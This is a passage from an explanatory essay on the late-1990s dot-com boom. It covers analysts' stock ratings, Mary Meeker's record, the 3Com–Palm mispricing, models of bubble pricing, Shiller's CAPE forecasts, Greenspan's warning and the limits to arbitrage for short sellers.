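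These figures give a rough base rate for a list of recommendations. Ten companies picked at random from Bessembinder's sample have about a 31% chance of including at least one of the 1,082, and about a 1.6% chance of including at least one of the 46. An analyst who had Amazon on the list in 1998 had therefore found something rare. But analysts don't pick at random, and one who covers a young industry that becomes enormous has better odds than these. The measure also favours big companies because it counts dollars, so a small company whose shares rose a hundredfold may not make the top 46.

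The same evidence can also be used to argue against following any stock list. If a few dozen companies make half the money, a short list will usually miss them, while an index fund is sure to own them. A client who follows a list is betting that the analyst can pick the rare winners often enough to make up for the other picks. One success is weak evidence of this skill, since hundreds of analysts were recommending internet stocks and some of them were bound to recommend Amazon.

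### Holding on

To end up with the $955,000 in the Amazon table, a client had to hold the stock while its value fell from $22,200 to $1,250. In 2013, Elfenbein asked, "Would you have had the nerve to hold on?" and admitted that he wouldn't have.

An investor needed nerve to collect Amazon's gains, but also some reason in 2001 to think the company would survive when similar ones were closing. In the ten-stock example, a client who sold the eventual winner once it had halved would have ended with $95 in total. But a rule of never selling would also have kept CMGI, which was down 96.5% from its peak in January 2001, nearly the same fall as Amazon's 94% by that autumn. The published ratings were little help, because many analysts had kept the same favourable rating on the survivors and the failures.

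### Mary Meeker's list

Mary Meeker, who covered internet companies for Morgan Stanley, was one of those analysts. *Barron's* called her "Queen of the Net" in 1998. Regulators never charged her, and after prices recovered, some of her picks were among the best of the era.

Meeker's long-range predictions were often good. In the spring of 1997 she forecast that Amazon would soon be worth more than the bookseller Barnes & Noble. *Meeker's smart call on Amazon* (Sellers, 2010) reports that this had happened by June 1998, when each was worth about $2.4 billion, and that by late 2010 Amazon was worth $78.8 billion and Barnes & Noble $829 million. Meeker also said throughout the boom that about 70% of internet companies would end up below their IPO price. By March 2004 the figure was 73%, she told Battelle (2004) in *June Column*.

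A warning about 70% of an industry is useful only if clients know which companies it applies to. In *Where Mary Meeker Went Wrong*, Elkind (2001) complained that Meeker never named any and only implied that they weren't hers. In May 2001 she covered 15 stocks and rated all but two "strong buy" or "outperform". She had never downgraded Priceline, Amazon, Yahoo or FreeMarkets, which had fallen by between 85% and 97%.

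She wasn't alone at Morgan Stanley. The SEC's 2003 complaint against the firm listed 13 stocks, including Priceline and FreeMarkets, that four senior analysts kept at "outperform" while the prices fell 74% to 96%. The firm's lowest rating, "underperform", was defined as applying to stocks likely to do worse than the others the analyst covered. Some stocks on any list must do worse than the rest, yet no more than six of the 1,030 stocks the firm covered in 2001 had that rating.

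Critics blamed the influence of investment banking. In 1998, while Morgan Stanley was competing to sell eBay's first shares, Meeker offered eBay's chief executive a draft of a glowing research report. The company chose Goldman Sachs, and Meeker published the report on the first day of trading. Mercer Bullard, a law professor and former SEC lawyer, called the practice "clearly unethical" in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators cited a Meg Whitman meeting in lawsuit against Wall Street firms*. The SEC's complaint also described how Morgan Stanley scored its analysts for pay, with banking revenue counting for 33% and stock picking for 9%. One analyst, whom the SEC did not name, ranked 70th of 111 at stock picking in 2000 and first in banking revenue, and earned about $8.7 million more than the year before.

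Meeker's defenders had a reasonable case as well. She turned down many deals, and told Battelle that she had been lead analyst on only seven of the 449 internet companies that went public in 1999 and 2000. Kent Womack, who had studied biased ratings in the early 1990s, told E-Commerce Times that the internet analysts "just got caught up like everyone else did". A federal judge dismissed eight shareholder suits against her in 2001, but CNN/Money reported that he did so because the suits were flawed, so the ruling isn't evidence that her ratings were sound. In the wider settlement Morgan Stanley paid $125 million without admitting wrongdoing, and regulators decided not to cite Meeker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Won’t Cite Morgan Analyst*.

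She defended her record with several numbers, and each needs some care.

She told Elkind that her picks at Morgan Stanley had created nearly $700 billion in wealth. About 88% of that came from AOL and three computer companies, Microsoft, Dell and Compaq. That leaves at most about $84 billion for all her other picks, including the dot-com stocks that made her famous. By Elkind's account, she had not been an important voice on the three computer companies for years.

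In 2004 Mary Meeker said that her favourably rated stocks had risen 50% a year on average over 11 years, including a gain of 78% in 2003 and a loss of 53% in 2000. If that is a simple average of yearly returns, it overstates what a client earned. A 78% gain and a 53% loss average 12.5% a year, but $100 that goes through both ends up as $84. *Mary Meeker 2.0* (Serwer, 2006) reported that, by Morgan Stanley's own count, her picks had beaten the S&P 500 in 11 of 13 years. That count gives the 53% loss in 2000 the same weight as any other miss.

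Serwer tried a cleaner test, using the five stocks listed at the start of *The Internet Report*, the 1995 study that made her name. By 2006 AOL and Cisco were still well up and Intuit had matched the market. Ascend and Cascade had become part of Lucent, which had lost money for its shareholders. He concluded that she was neither a seer nor "a purveyor of dogs". Five stocks are too few to settle much, but because she named them in advance, they are better evidence than a list of winners drawn up afterwards.

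In the spring of 2001 she made her boldest forecast, telling Elkind that within two to three years the leading companies on her list would together be worth more than at the height of the boom. In 2004 she told Battelle that the four largest internet companies, eBay, Yahoo Japan, Yahoo and Amazon, had together been worth about $220 billion at their peaks and $16 billion at their lows, and were now worth $155 billion. Even these companies, which had come through best, were still about 30% below their peak value when her deadline passed. The forecast later came true many times over, as Amazon alone is now worth more than $2 trillion. Priceline, now Booking Holdings, which Elkind treated as a plain failure at $4 a share, passed its 1999 peak in 2013.

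Mary Meeker argued at Stanford in May 2001 that her team had made the best calls possible with the knowledge available at the time, according to Stanford Business School's *Influential Internet Analyst Mary Meeker Defends Internet's Future Despite Downturn* (2001). That is hard to reconcile with her earlier writing. In 1991 she published rules for technology investors, one of which was to sell when everyone was interested in technology. Tech Insider's *Mary G. Meeker* quotes her 1999 warning that the losses on new internet companies would be "HUGE", but her ratings didn't reflect the danger.

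She told Serwer in 2006 that she "absolutely" wished she had downgraded stocks in 2000. At the time, she had said she found it hard to downgrade a company she believed in over the long term. But downgrading a stock needn't mean giving up on the company. A client who sold Amazon near its peak of $106 and bought it back at $15, the price when Elkind's article appeared, would have ended up with seven times as many shares. Nobody could have counted on timing it that well, but even a sale in 2000 with much worse timing would have left a believer in Amazon far better off.

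## Whether prices were irrational, and how the warnings fared

The right price of a share depends on profits the company has yet to earn, so anyone who calls a price irrational must first assume how large those profits will be and what return investors should want for the risk. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because every test of whether prices are right is also a test of the tester's model of value.

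This difficulty doesn't arise when the same asset sells at two prices at the same moment, because at least one of them is wrong, whatever happens later.

### 3Com and Palm

3Com, a profitable maker of computer network equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, eight days before the Nasdaq peaked, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, used the first day's closing prices to subtract the value of those 1.525 Palm shares from the price of one 3Com share.

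- Palm closed at $95.06, so the Palm shares due on each 3Com share were worth 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97.
- 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before.
- The rest of 3Com therefore had an implied value of $81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16 a share, or about −$22 billion in all.

The rest of 3Com included a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Shares can't have a negative value, so 3Com's should have cost at least $145 each.

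An investor could buy 150 Palm shares for $14,259, or pay $8,181 for 100 shares of 3Com, receive 152 Palm shares later in the year, and get the rest of 3Com for nothing. Yet investors held as much as $2.5 billion of Palm directly. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* explained the arithmetic the next day, but the gap lasted about two months. It closed when 3Com got tax approval and announced the date it would distribute the Palm shares. From the first day's close to the day before the distribution, in late July, Palm's shares fell 61% and 3Com's fell 17%.

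Lamont and Thaler found 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000. In six, the rest of the parent company clearly had a negative value, which lasted at least two months in five cases. All six involved technology companies. One, the online auction company uBid, sold its first shares in December 1998, so such prices weren't confined to the last weeks of the boom.

Informed investors couldn't close the gap because selling Palm short was very expensive or impossible. That explains why the price stayed wrong, but not why anyone paid $95 for Palm.

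Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, reply that publicly traded Palm shares and the Palm shares held by 3Com were different assets. Owners of the traded shares could lend them to short sellers, who paid as much as 60% a year to borrow them, but 3Com couldn't lend the shares it held. In their example, a $100 traded share consists of $28 in expected lending fees and a $72 claim on Palm, so the Palm shares due on each 3Com share are worth 1.5 × $72 = $108, not $150. 3Com also had the right to delay or cancel the handover.

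This reply must explain a large gap. If the rest of 3Com was worth only its $10 a share in cash, the market was valuing each Palm share inside 3Com at ($81.81 − $10) ÷ 1.525 = $47, about half the traded price. The reply can account for the other half only if investors expected very high lending fees for months or seriously doubted the handover. But even if the handover had been cancelled, 3Com would still have owned 95% of Palm.

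Cherkes and colleagues also acknowledge a remaining puzzle. Short sellers sell the shares they borrow, so some investors must end up holding Palm without lending it. Those investors would have done better with 3Com unless they were very pessimistic about the handover. And if half of Palm's price consisted of lending fees, the price was still far above what Palm's expected profits justified.

The Palm case shows that some buyers of technology shares ignored simple arithmetic that newspapers had printed. It doesn't show that Cisco, or the Nasdaq as a whole, was overpriced, because the traded Palm shares were worth a few billion dollars in a market worth trillions.

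### How uncertainty can justify a high price

Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, accept that some investors behaved irrationally, and cite the Palm case themselves. They argue that the level of the Nasdaq can be explained without it. Their argument starts from a standard formula:

P/D = 1/(r − g)

The share price is P = D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly growth rate of the dividend. If investors require 20% and know that the dividend will grow by 10% a year, the price is D/0.10, or 10 times the dividend.

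If growth is instead equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average is still 10%, but the price is the average of 1/0.15 = 6.7 and 1/0.05 = 20, which is 13.3 times the dividend. Uncertainty raises the price by a third because the higher growth rate adds more than the lower one takes away. The effect is much stronger when investors accept a lower return. If they require only 16%, the price is 16.7 times the dividend when growth is known to be 10%, and 54.5 times when it is uncertain.

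Pastor and Veronesi give the example of a share that costs 50 times its dividend when investors require a 20% annual return. If dividend growth is known, it has to be 18% a year for ever to justify that price. If growth is uncertain, with every rate in a range equally likely and a standard deviation of 4 points, an average of 13.06% is enough. But the range then extends to just under 20%, and nearly three quarters of the price comes from the one-in-seven chance that growth exceeds 18% for ever, which no company achieves. In their full model, a company's unusually high profits instead fade slowly and then end at some unknown date, when competitors arrive.

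The idea fits what later happened to the recommended companies. Bessembinder found that a few stocks produced most of the market's gains, but a buyer in 1999 could not have known which ones. Bill Miller, a fund manager at Legg Mason, defended owning Amazon that year on the same grounds, arguing that he could gain far more if he was right than he would lose if he was wrong.

To test the idea, Pastor and Veronesi calculated how uncertain investors must have been to pay the Nasdaq's prices on 10 March 2000. The uncertainty was high, but they judged it plausible because it would also make prices swing about as widely as they did. As further signs of uncertainty, they point to technology companies going public unusually young, with short records, and to share prices reacting unusually strongly to earnings reports.

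Some degree of uncertainty will justify almost any price, so the argument rests almost entirely on the price swings, and excited speculators would also make prices swing widely. The model also assumes that shares on the older exchanges were fairly priced, and uses those prices to estimate the return investors required. If those prices were too high as well, the low estimate would reflect general over-optimism rather than a willingness to accept low returns. Pastor and Veronesi answer the question in their title with "Not necessarily", which is about as much as their evidence supports.

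In their model, share prices should fall relative to profits as a new technology's prospects become clearer and uncertainty shrinks, even if no one was foolish. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this to AI shares, and notes that the model can't predict when a boom will end or whether it will end badly.

### Fama's demand for a predictable fall

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist, shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen. In his prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". On this definition, a crash alone does not prove there was a bubble, because the decline must also have been predictable. Shiller's definition concerns how enthusiasm spreads among investors and does not require a predictable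 decline.

In WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013), Fama complained that the media finds somebody who predicted the last crash but never checks that person's earlier predictions to see whether the success was luck. He said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles. Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, responded to the challenge using data on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a case as a crash if prices then fell by 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

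| Industries after the rise | Number | Average return, next year | Average return, next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| Did not crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

An industry's odds of crashing rose steeply with how far it had outperformed the market. Of industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points in two years, 20% crashed, compared with 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. These rates were higher than one would expect from the industries' past volatility.

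Still, the average return was unremarkable, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Computer software qualified in August 1978 and returned another 128% over the next two years. It qualified again in March 1999, rose another 59% over eleven months, and then fell, leaving it down 36% two years after the signal. Even the industries that crashed rose by an average of 30% first. Someone who sold on the signal would have been right slightly more than half the time and, on average, no better off than someone who moved into the rest of the stock market.

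Moving into cash would have worked better, because the market as a whole also returned about 0% in the two years after these rises. Both it and the industries trailed Treasury bills by about 10 points. Sharp rises in one industry therefore tended to come when it was a bad time to own any shares. But four of the 40 cases come from the 1928–29 boom and four from the late 1990s, so the average depends heavily on a handful of episodes.

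In other countries Greenwood and colleagues found 107 such rises between 1987 and 2012, of which 53 led to a crash. Average returns were again no worse than the local market's.

They then asked whether anything besides the price rise itself could distinguish the rises that ended in crashes from the rest. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares, new companies' share prices had risen faster than old ones', and the rise had sped up towards the end. These signs also predicted lower returns. Testing many possible signs on 40 cases will turn up some that work by luck, but at least five held up after a correction for this, and high volatility and share issuance also worked abroad.

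This evidence meets Fama's demand only in part. A sharp price rise makes a crash much more likely, and when a few other signs accompany it, one can expect poor returns on average, but no sign identified the peak. The evidence also doesn't prove that buyers were irrational. In Pastor and Veronesi's account, a young industry may well fail or may make a fortune, so its shares should show this wide spread of outcomes. But rational investors would normally want a higher return for bearing that risk, and buyers didn't get one.

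### The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio

Industries can be compared with the market, but a warning about the whole market needs another yardstick. Shiller popularized one, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which is the price of a stock index divided by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years.

The ratio uses average earnings over ten years because profits collapse in recessions. Suppose an index usually earns $40 a year, and in a recession its earnings drop to $10 and its price to $600. The ordinary price-earnings ratio is then 60, which makes shares look very expensive just after a fall. The ten-year average is (9 × $40 + $10) ÷ 10 = $37, which gives a ratio of about 16.

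Shiller and John Campbell, a Harvard economist, published their best-known study of the ratio in 1998. As *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* describes it, they used American data going back to 1871 and fitted an equation of this kind:

real return over the next ten years = a + b × CAPE + error

Since b is negative, a high ratio today goes with low returns over the coming decade. Shiller had already used these regressions for a forecast in 1996, when the S&P 500 stood at 29 times its ten-year average earnings, according to *Semi-Rational Exuberance*, a Project Syndicate column by the economist Brad DeLong. Shiller forecast that the index would lose value after inflation over the decade to January 2006, and that even with dividends investors would earn a real return of about zero, compared with the usual return of about 6% a year.

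A rough calculation can produce a forecast of zero. If average earnings grow by 2% a year after inflation and dividends add another 2%, the return is about 4% a year while the ratio stays the same. A fall in the ratio from 29 to 20 over ten years would take about 3.6% a year off the price, leaving almost no return. The forecast therefore depends on the ratio falling back towards its old average.

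### Scoring Shiller

The ratio did not fall back far enough in time for the forecast to come true. DeLong calculated that investors earned about 6% a year after inflation in the decade to January 2006, so the forecast was off by almost an entire normal return. He attributed about a third of the error to faster productivity growth from new technology, a third to a shift of income from wages to profits, and a third to investors' greater tolerance for risk, which had raised price-earnings ratios by about 20%. DeLong had found Shiller's case compelling in 1996 and still thought it a reasonable but very risky bet.

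The next table shows how Shiller's warnings fared over the ten years that the regression was meant to cover. All the ratios except the first come from Shiller's series, and the returns include dividends and are adjusted for inflation.

| Start | Occasion | Ratio | Real return per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | First forecast | 29 | About +6% |
| End of 1997 | Just before the 1998 article | 33 | About +3% |
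| 24 March 2000 | Month of *Irrational Exuberance* | 43 | About −3% |
| Mid-August 2014 | Newspaper column | Just above 25 | About +10% |

Shiller was badly wrong in 1996, half right in 1998 and right in 2000. His 1996 forecast briefly came true on 9 March 2009, when someone who had bought stocks at the time of the forecast, thirteen years earlier, and reinvested every dividend had earned almost exactly nothing after inflation. But that was the lowest close of the financial crisis, and many wrong forecasts can look right if the forecaster picks the end date.

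The 2014 warning did worst. According to CEPR (2014), Shiller noted that the ratio was above 25, against a historical average of 15, and that a plunge had followed shortly after each earlier time it crossed 25. The dot-com plunge took longer than "shortly" suggests, since by DeLong's figure the ratio was already 29 in 1996, about four years earlier. DeLong replied that in most of the earlier cases, people who held on for ten years still had a gain after inflation. The S&P 500 stood at 1,955 just before Shiller's column appeared. It never closed more than 7% below that level afterward, and it ended 2025 at 6,846.

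Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) defended the CAPE ratio when it had reached 32, about twice its long-run norm of 16.6. Jeremy Grantham, an investor known for warning about high ratios, had just suggested that this time might be different because large companies had gained monopoly power. The article answered that monopoly power explains high past profits much better than it predicts their growth. If low interest rates explain the high prices, investors have accepted low future returns, so that explanation supports the ratio's forecast of low returns.

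The logic is sound, but the S&P 500 returned about 10.5% a year after inflation from the end of 2017 to the end of 2025. The decade runs to the end of 2027, and a real fall of about a fifth by then would bring the ten-year return down to the historical 6%.

There are two good reasons not to trust the regression too far. First, it rests on very little evidence. The first ten-year average of earnings ends in 1881, so by 1996 there had been only eleven complete decades that didn't overlap. A chart with a dot for every month makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because neighbouring dots share almost all of their ten years. Second, accounting rules have changed. *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* argues that newer rules, which make companies report losses when their assets fall in value, have lowered reported earnings, so the ratio's forecasts are now too pessimistic.

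At the end of 2025 the ratio was about 40, a level it had exceeded only around the 2000 peak. Stock returns were terrible in the decade after that peak, but that is only one case.

### Scoring Greenspan

Greenspan named no price and no date in December 1996, so strictly he made no forecast to score. We can instead score the decision of a listener who took his question as a warning and moved from shares into cash. The table shows the later value of $100 invested on the day of the speech in the S&P 500 or in Treasury bills. The figures that include dividends and the figures for bills are rounded estimates.

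| Date | S&P 500 | Shares, without dividends | Shares, dividends reinvested | Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | 744 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 24 March 2000 (peak) | 1,527 | $205 | $216 | $117 |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 777 | $104 | $113 | $129 |
| 5 December 2006 | 1,415 | $190 | $223 | $143 |
| 9 March 2009 (low) | 677 | $91 | $112 | $152 |
| End of 2025 | 6,846 | $920 | $1,560 | $190 |

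An investor who heeded the warning looked foolish in 2000, sensible in 2002, foolish in 2006, sensible in 2009 and very foolish by 2025. The warning looks better when dividends are left out. In March 2009 the index was 9% below its level on the night of the speech, but a shareholder who had reinvested dividends was up 12%, or down about 16% after inflation.

The choice of index matters too. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks thirty large companies, closed at 6,437 on the day of the speech and at 6,547 at its 2009 low. The Nasdaq's 2009 low was slightly below its level at the end of 1996.

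Ten years after Greenspan's December 1996 warning, Wharton finance professor Jeremy Siegel argued in *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered* (2006) that the market had not been in a bubble when Greenspan spoke. If it had been overvalued then, he reasoned, the following decade would have brought poor returns, and it hadn't. *The Economist* had argued in 2002 that the Federal Reserve should have burst the bubble sooner, but Siegel thought Greenspan had been wise to back away from the warning. He believed exuberance did arrive, but later and on a smaller scale than the critics thought.

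The ten-year horizon was fair because Shiller had chosen it. But the test depends on the closing price being reasonable. If the market was also too high in December 2006, a good return up to that day is weak evidence that 1996 prices were sensible. Twenty-seven months later the index had lost more than half its value, and the same reasoning would by then have favored Greenspan.

The longer record supports Siegel. Someone who bought the S&P 500 on the day of the speech and held it to the end of 2025 earned about 9.9% a year, close to the 10.1% that the American market has returned since 1926. The price at the end of 2025 may have been too high, but even if the index had then halved overnight, the return would still have been about 7.3% a year. On those figures, it is hard to call the S&P 500 badly overpriced in December 1996. The same figures don't show that prices were reasonable in March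 2000, when the index was twice as high.

Greenspan feared a long contraction like Japan's that would harm the wider economy, a narrower worry than the one investors heard. Japan's main share index took until 2024 to pass its 1989 peak, far longer than the American indexes took to recover, and the American recession of 2001 was short. Roytburg (2026), in *The man who invented the Fed’s magic trick just died*, argues that Greenspan was right to let the internet boom run, because the economy withstood the collapse in share prices, but catastrophically wrong to trust the banks during the housing boom that followed.

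Greenspan died in June 2026, aged 100. Alan Blinder, who was vice chair of the Federal Reserve under Greenspan, told Roytburg that the prices of some AI-related companies looked "wild". "The question is, are they crazy?" he said, and compared it to the question Greenspan faced in the late 1990s.

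## Why overpricing can outlast those who bet against it

Palm's shares stayed far too expensive for about two months after newspapers printed the arithmetic showing they were overpriced. A whole market can stay too expensive for years. People who are sure a price is too high can sell short, and if enough of them do, their selling should bring the price down. Economists call the costs and risks that hinder this "limits to arbitrage". Investors say more bluntly that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent.

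### Where the saying comes from

Most people credit the line to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who died in 1946. The journalist Jason Zweig, in *Keynes*, offered readers ten dollars for a primary source. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky had already called the line apocryphal, and the Keynes scholar Donald Moggridge told Zweig that "there is no evidence". Nobody seems to have claimed the prize, according to Ritholtz in *Assume Nothing; Question Everything; Verify All*.

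The earliest firmly dated printing of the phrase is in a *Forbes* column by the economist Gary Shilling on 15 February 1993. WIST (2017), a quotations website, gives his wording as "Markets can remain irrational a lot longer than you and I can remain solvent." Shilling may have been repeating a phrase he had heard, since Zweig, who worked at *Forbes*, remembered it going around there in the late 1980s. Popik, who collects early uses of American expressions, also lists a *Business Week* snippet from Google Books, dated only 1992, that credits Keynes. If that date is right, the attribution to Keynes is older than Shilling's column.

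*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) opens with a 1936 passage in which Keynes argued that people who invest on long-term value run greater risks than people who try to guess what the crowd will do.

### How a short seller runs out of money

Suppose a fund with $100 sells short five shares at $10 each. It now holds $150 in cash and owes five shares.

| Share price | Cost of the shares owed | What the fund is worth | Short position as a share of the fund |
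|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 | $100 | 50% |
| $20 | $100 | $50 | 200% |
| $25 | $125 | $25 | 500% |
| $30 | $150 | Nothing | – |
| $2, if the fund lasts that long | $10 | $140 | 7% |

If a stock's price triples before it collapses, a fund that shorted the stock can run out of money too early to benefit from the collapse. In practice it would fail sooner, because the broker demands more cash as the price rises and can close the position if the fund doesn't pay.

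The last column shows why short selling is harder than buying. When a share that a fund owns falls, it becomes a smaller part of the portfolio, so the fund has less at risk, whereas a losing short position becomes a larger part. At $20, this fund's short position is worth twice as much as the fund itself. To get back to the 50% it started with, the fund must buy back three quarters of the shares it owes, for $75. If the price then drops to $2, the fund ends up with $72.50. It has lost more than a quarter of its money even though the share fell 80%, as it expected.

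These price moves are mild by the standards of 1999. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson studied 400 internet companies and put the sector's gain over the roughly two years to February 2000 at more than 1,000%. A fund with $100 that sold short just $10 of those shares at the start would have lost everything unless it bought some back first.

Their index of internet shares stood at 200 at the end of November 1998, 830 a year later and 1,030 on 1 March 2000, then fell to 430 by the end of April. Someone who sold short in November 1998 and managed to keep the position open was still losing money after that fall, because the index was more than double its starting level.

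Short sellers reduced their risk only a little by spreading the bet over many companies. Between January 1999 and February 2000, more than 90% of internet companies had their shares rise 80% or more in at least one stretch of 22 trading days. These jumps came at different times, but a portfolio with equal money in every company in the sector still gained 64% in its best month. A fund with $100 and a $50 short position across the sector would have lost $32 that month.

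### Noise trader risk

The case for trusting market prices relies on arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or something very similar, where it is expensive. Milton Friedman (1953) and Eugene Fama (1965) argued that investors with mistaken opinions lose money to informed ones through arbitrage and eventually drop out of the market.

Even the simplest arbitrage requires cash. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one priced at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An investor buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down DM6,500 in deposits. The two prices must meet by the delivery date, so an investor who holds both contracts until then is certain to make DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the exchange demands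 DM5,000 at once, and an investor who can't pay it has to close the trade at a loss.

De Long and colleagues modeled how this kind of danger affects prices. Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever, so there is no doubt about what either will earn. Anyone can always exchange the safe asset for $1. The risky one exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on what people will pay. Some investors are noise traders, who act on worthless information as if it gave them an edge and misjudge next period's price by an amount that changes unpredictably. The others are informed. Everyone buys in one period and has to sell in the next.

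An informed investor chooses how much of the risky asset to own with this formula:

holding = (r + E − (1 + r)p) ÷ (2γσ²)

Here p is today's price, E is the price the investor expects on average next period, r is both the dividend and the safe rate of interest, σ² is the variance of next period's price, and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The top line is the expected gain on one unit, compared with earning the safe rate on the same money. A negative answer means the investor sells short.

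Suppose an asset worth $1 sells for $1.20, r is 5%, and the informed investor expects a price of $1.15 next period. The numerator is 0.05 + 1.15 − 1.26 = −0.06, so a short seller expects to make 6 cents a unit. With γ at 1 and a standard deviation of 10 cents, the investor sells 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3 units short. If the standard deviation is 30 cents, the expected profit per unit is the same, but the investor sells only a third of a unit short, one-ninth as much.

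By Ofek and Richardson's figures, the typical internet share had a daily standard deviation of 7.3%, against 3.0% for other shares, which makes its variance 5.9 times as large. An investor who was equally cautious about both kinds would therefore have bet about a sixth as much against an internet share as against an equally overpriced non-internet share.

Mistaken opinions can therefore keep a price wrong because they are unpredictable. Under the formula, an informed investor can even end up buying an overpriced asset. If the price expected next period is $1.22 instead of $1.15, the top line of the formula becomes +0.01, and the investor buys, although everyone informed knows the asset is worth $1.

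De Long and colleagues also found a gap in Friedman's argument. Optimistic noise traders own more of the risky asset than informed investors do, and part of its return compensates investors for price swings that the noise traders themselves cause. These traders can earn more than informed investors on average, so losses won't necessarily drive them out.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone has to sell next period. Investors with their own money and decades to wait could ignore most of these swings, but professional investors, who know the most, mostly manage other people's money.

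### Clients who leave after a loss

Shleifer and Vishny modeled a fund manager who knows an asset's true value and whose clients can withdraw their money. The clients don't know the value and see only the fund's results.

Suppose the whole supply of an asset will certainly be worth $100 in the third period. In the first period, pessimistic noise traders will spend only $80 on it and the fund spends the $10 it has, so the price is $90. In the second period, the noise traders become more pessimistic and will spend only $60. The price is then $60 plus whatever the fund has left, which depends on its clients.

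| What clients do for each 1% the fund loses | Second-period price | Money left in the fund | Certain gain to the third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave their money in | $67.50 | $7.50 | 48% |
| Withdraw another 1% | $64.29 | $4.29 | 56% |
| Withdraw another 2% | $60.00 | Nothing | 67% |

In the bottom row, the fund has lost a third of its money on the trade and its clients have withdrawn the other two thirds. The potential gain is largest when the fund has nothing left to invest. Withdrawals also push the price further from its true value, which deepens the loss and leads to more withdrawals. A manager who expects this will hold back some cash in the first period, so the price also starts further from $100.

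Clients who leave a manager after a bad year may be acting reasonably. The loss could come from bad luck, from a mispricing that got worse, or from a poor manager, and outsiders have trouble telling which. The more managers differ in ability, the more sense it makes to leave after a loss.

The example uses an underpriced asset, but the same thing happens to a fund that shorts an overpriced one, or to a fund that owns unfashionable shares while other investors are buying fashionable ones.

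### Waiting for others to sell

Neither argument explains why a well-informed investor would want to own overpriced shares for long. Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) offers a reason that applies even to investors with no clients or debts.

In their model, a share's price rises above what it is worth, and informed investors discover this one after another without knowing how many others already know. No single investor can bring the price down, but it will collapse once enough of them have sold. Brunnermeier, in lecture slides, calls this a "delicate, difficult, dangerous" timing game. Only those who sell before the collapse get the high price, but anyone who sells long before it misses months of gains.

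An investor might hold a share that is worth $100 but trades at $150, and that rises 5% a month until it collapses to $100. Holding it for another month gains $7.50 if the price survives and loses $50 if it doesn't, so holding is a good bet if the chance of a collapse that month is below 7.5 ÷ 57.5, or 13%. Once the price reaches $200, the gain is $10 and the loss $100, and the chance has to be below 9%. As the price climbs, investors need more confidence that others will wait to sell, and the price collapses when enough of them lose that confidence.

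Because the difficulty for those who bet against overpricing is timing, even minor news can set off a crash if everyone notices it on the same day. This may be why people have trouble finding the event that ended the dot-com boom in March 2000. Ofek and Richardson found no single piece of news that could account for the fall.

### Shares to borrow and shares to sell

Ofek and Richardson's explanation is more mechanical. Suppose a company has one share, and five investors value it at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50. If nobody can sell short, the most optimistic investor gets the share, at a price somewhere above $40. If each investor can instead either own one share or sell one short, the price settles between $20 and $30. At that price, three investors want to buy, and the one real share plus two sold short meet their demand. The price has fallen by at least a quarter, although no investor has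 changed their valuation of the company.

Internet shares were hard to borrow because few were in circulation. A company going public typically sold only 15 to 20% of its shares, and its underwriters made the existing owners promise not to sell the rest, usually for 180 days. Ofek and Richardson found that short sellers had borrowed an average of 2.8% of internet companies' shares in February 2000, compared with 1.8% for other companies, even though most shares of recently listed companies weren't available.

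Internet shares were also more expensive to borrow than other shares. A short seller leaves the money from the sale with the share lender, who pays interest on it but pays less when the shares are hard to find. Lenders paid about 1.1 percentage points less on internet shares than on others. Nearly half of internet shares were in the tenth of all shares with the lowest interest rates.

That is evidence that shares were scarce, but not that borrowing them was prohibitively expensive. A fee of about one percentage point a year is tiny compared with the losses short sellers suffered when prices rose. Investors could also have bet on a fall through options, which give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, by Griffin, Harris and colleagues, cites research showing that this was possible in early 2000 and that sophisticated investors mostly didn't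 do it. Fear that prices would rise over the next month probably held back more of them than a shortage of shares did. Palm, whose shares were very expensive to borrow, was an extreme case.

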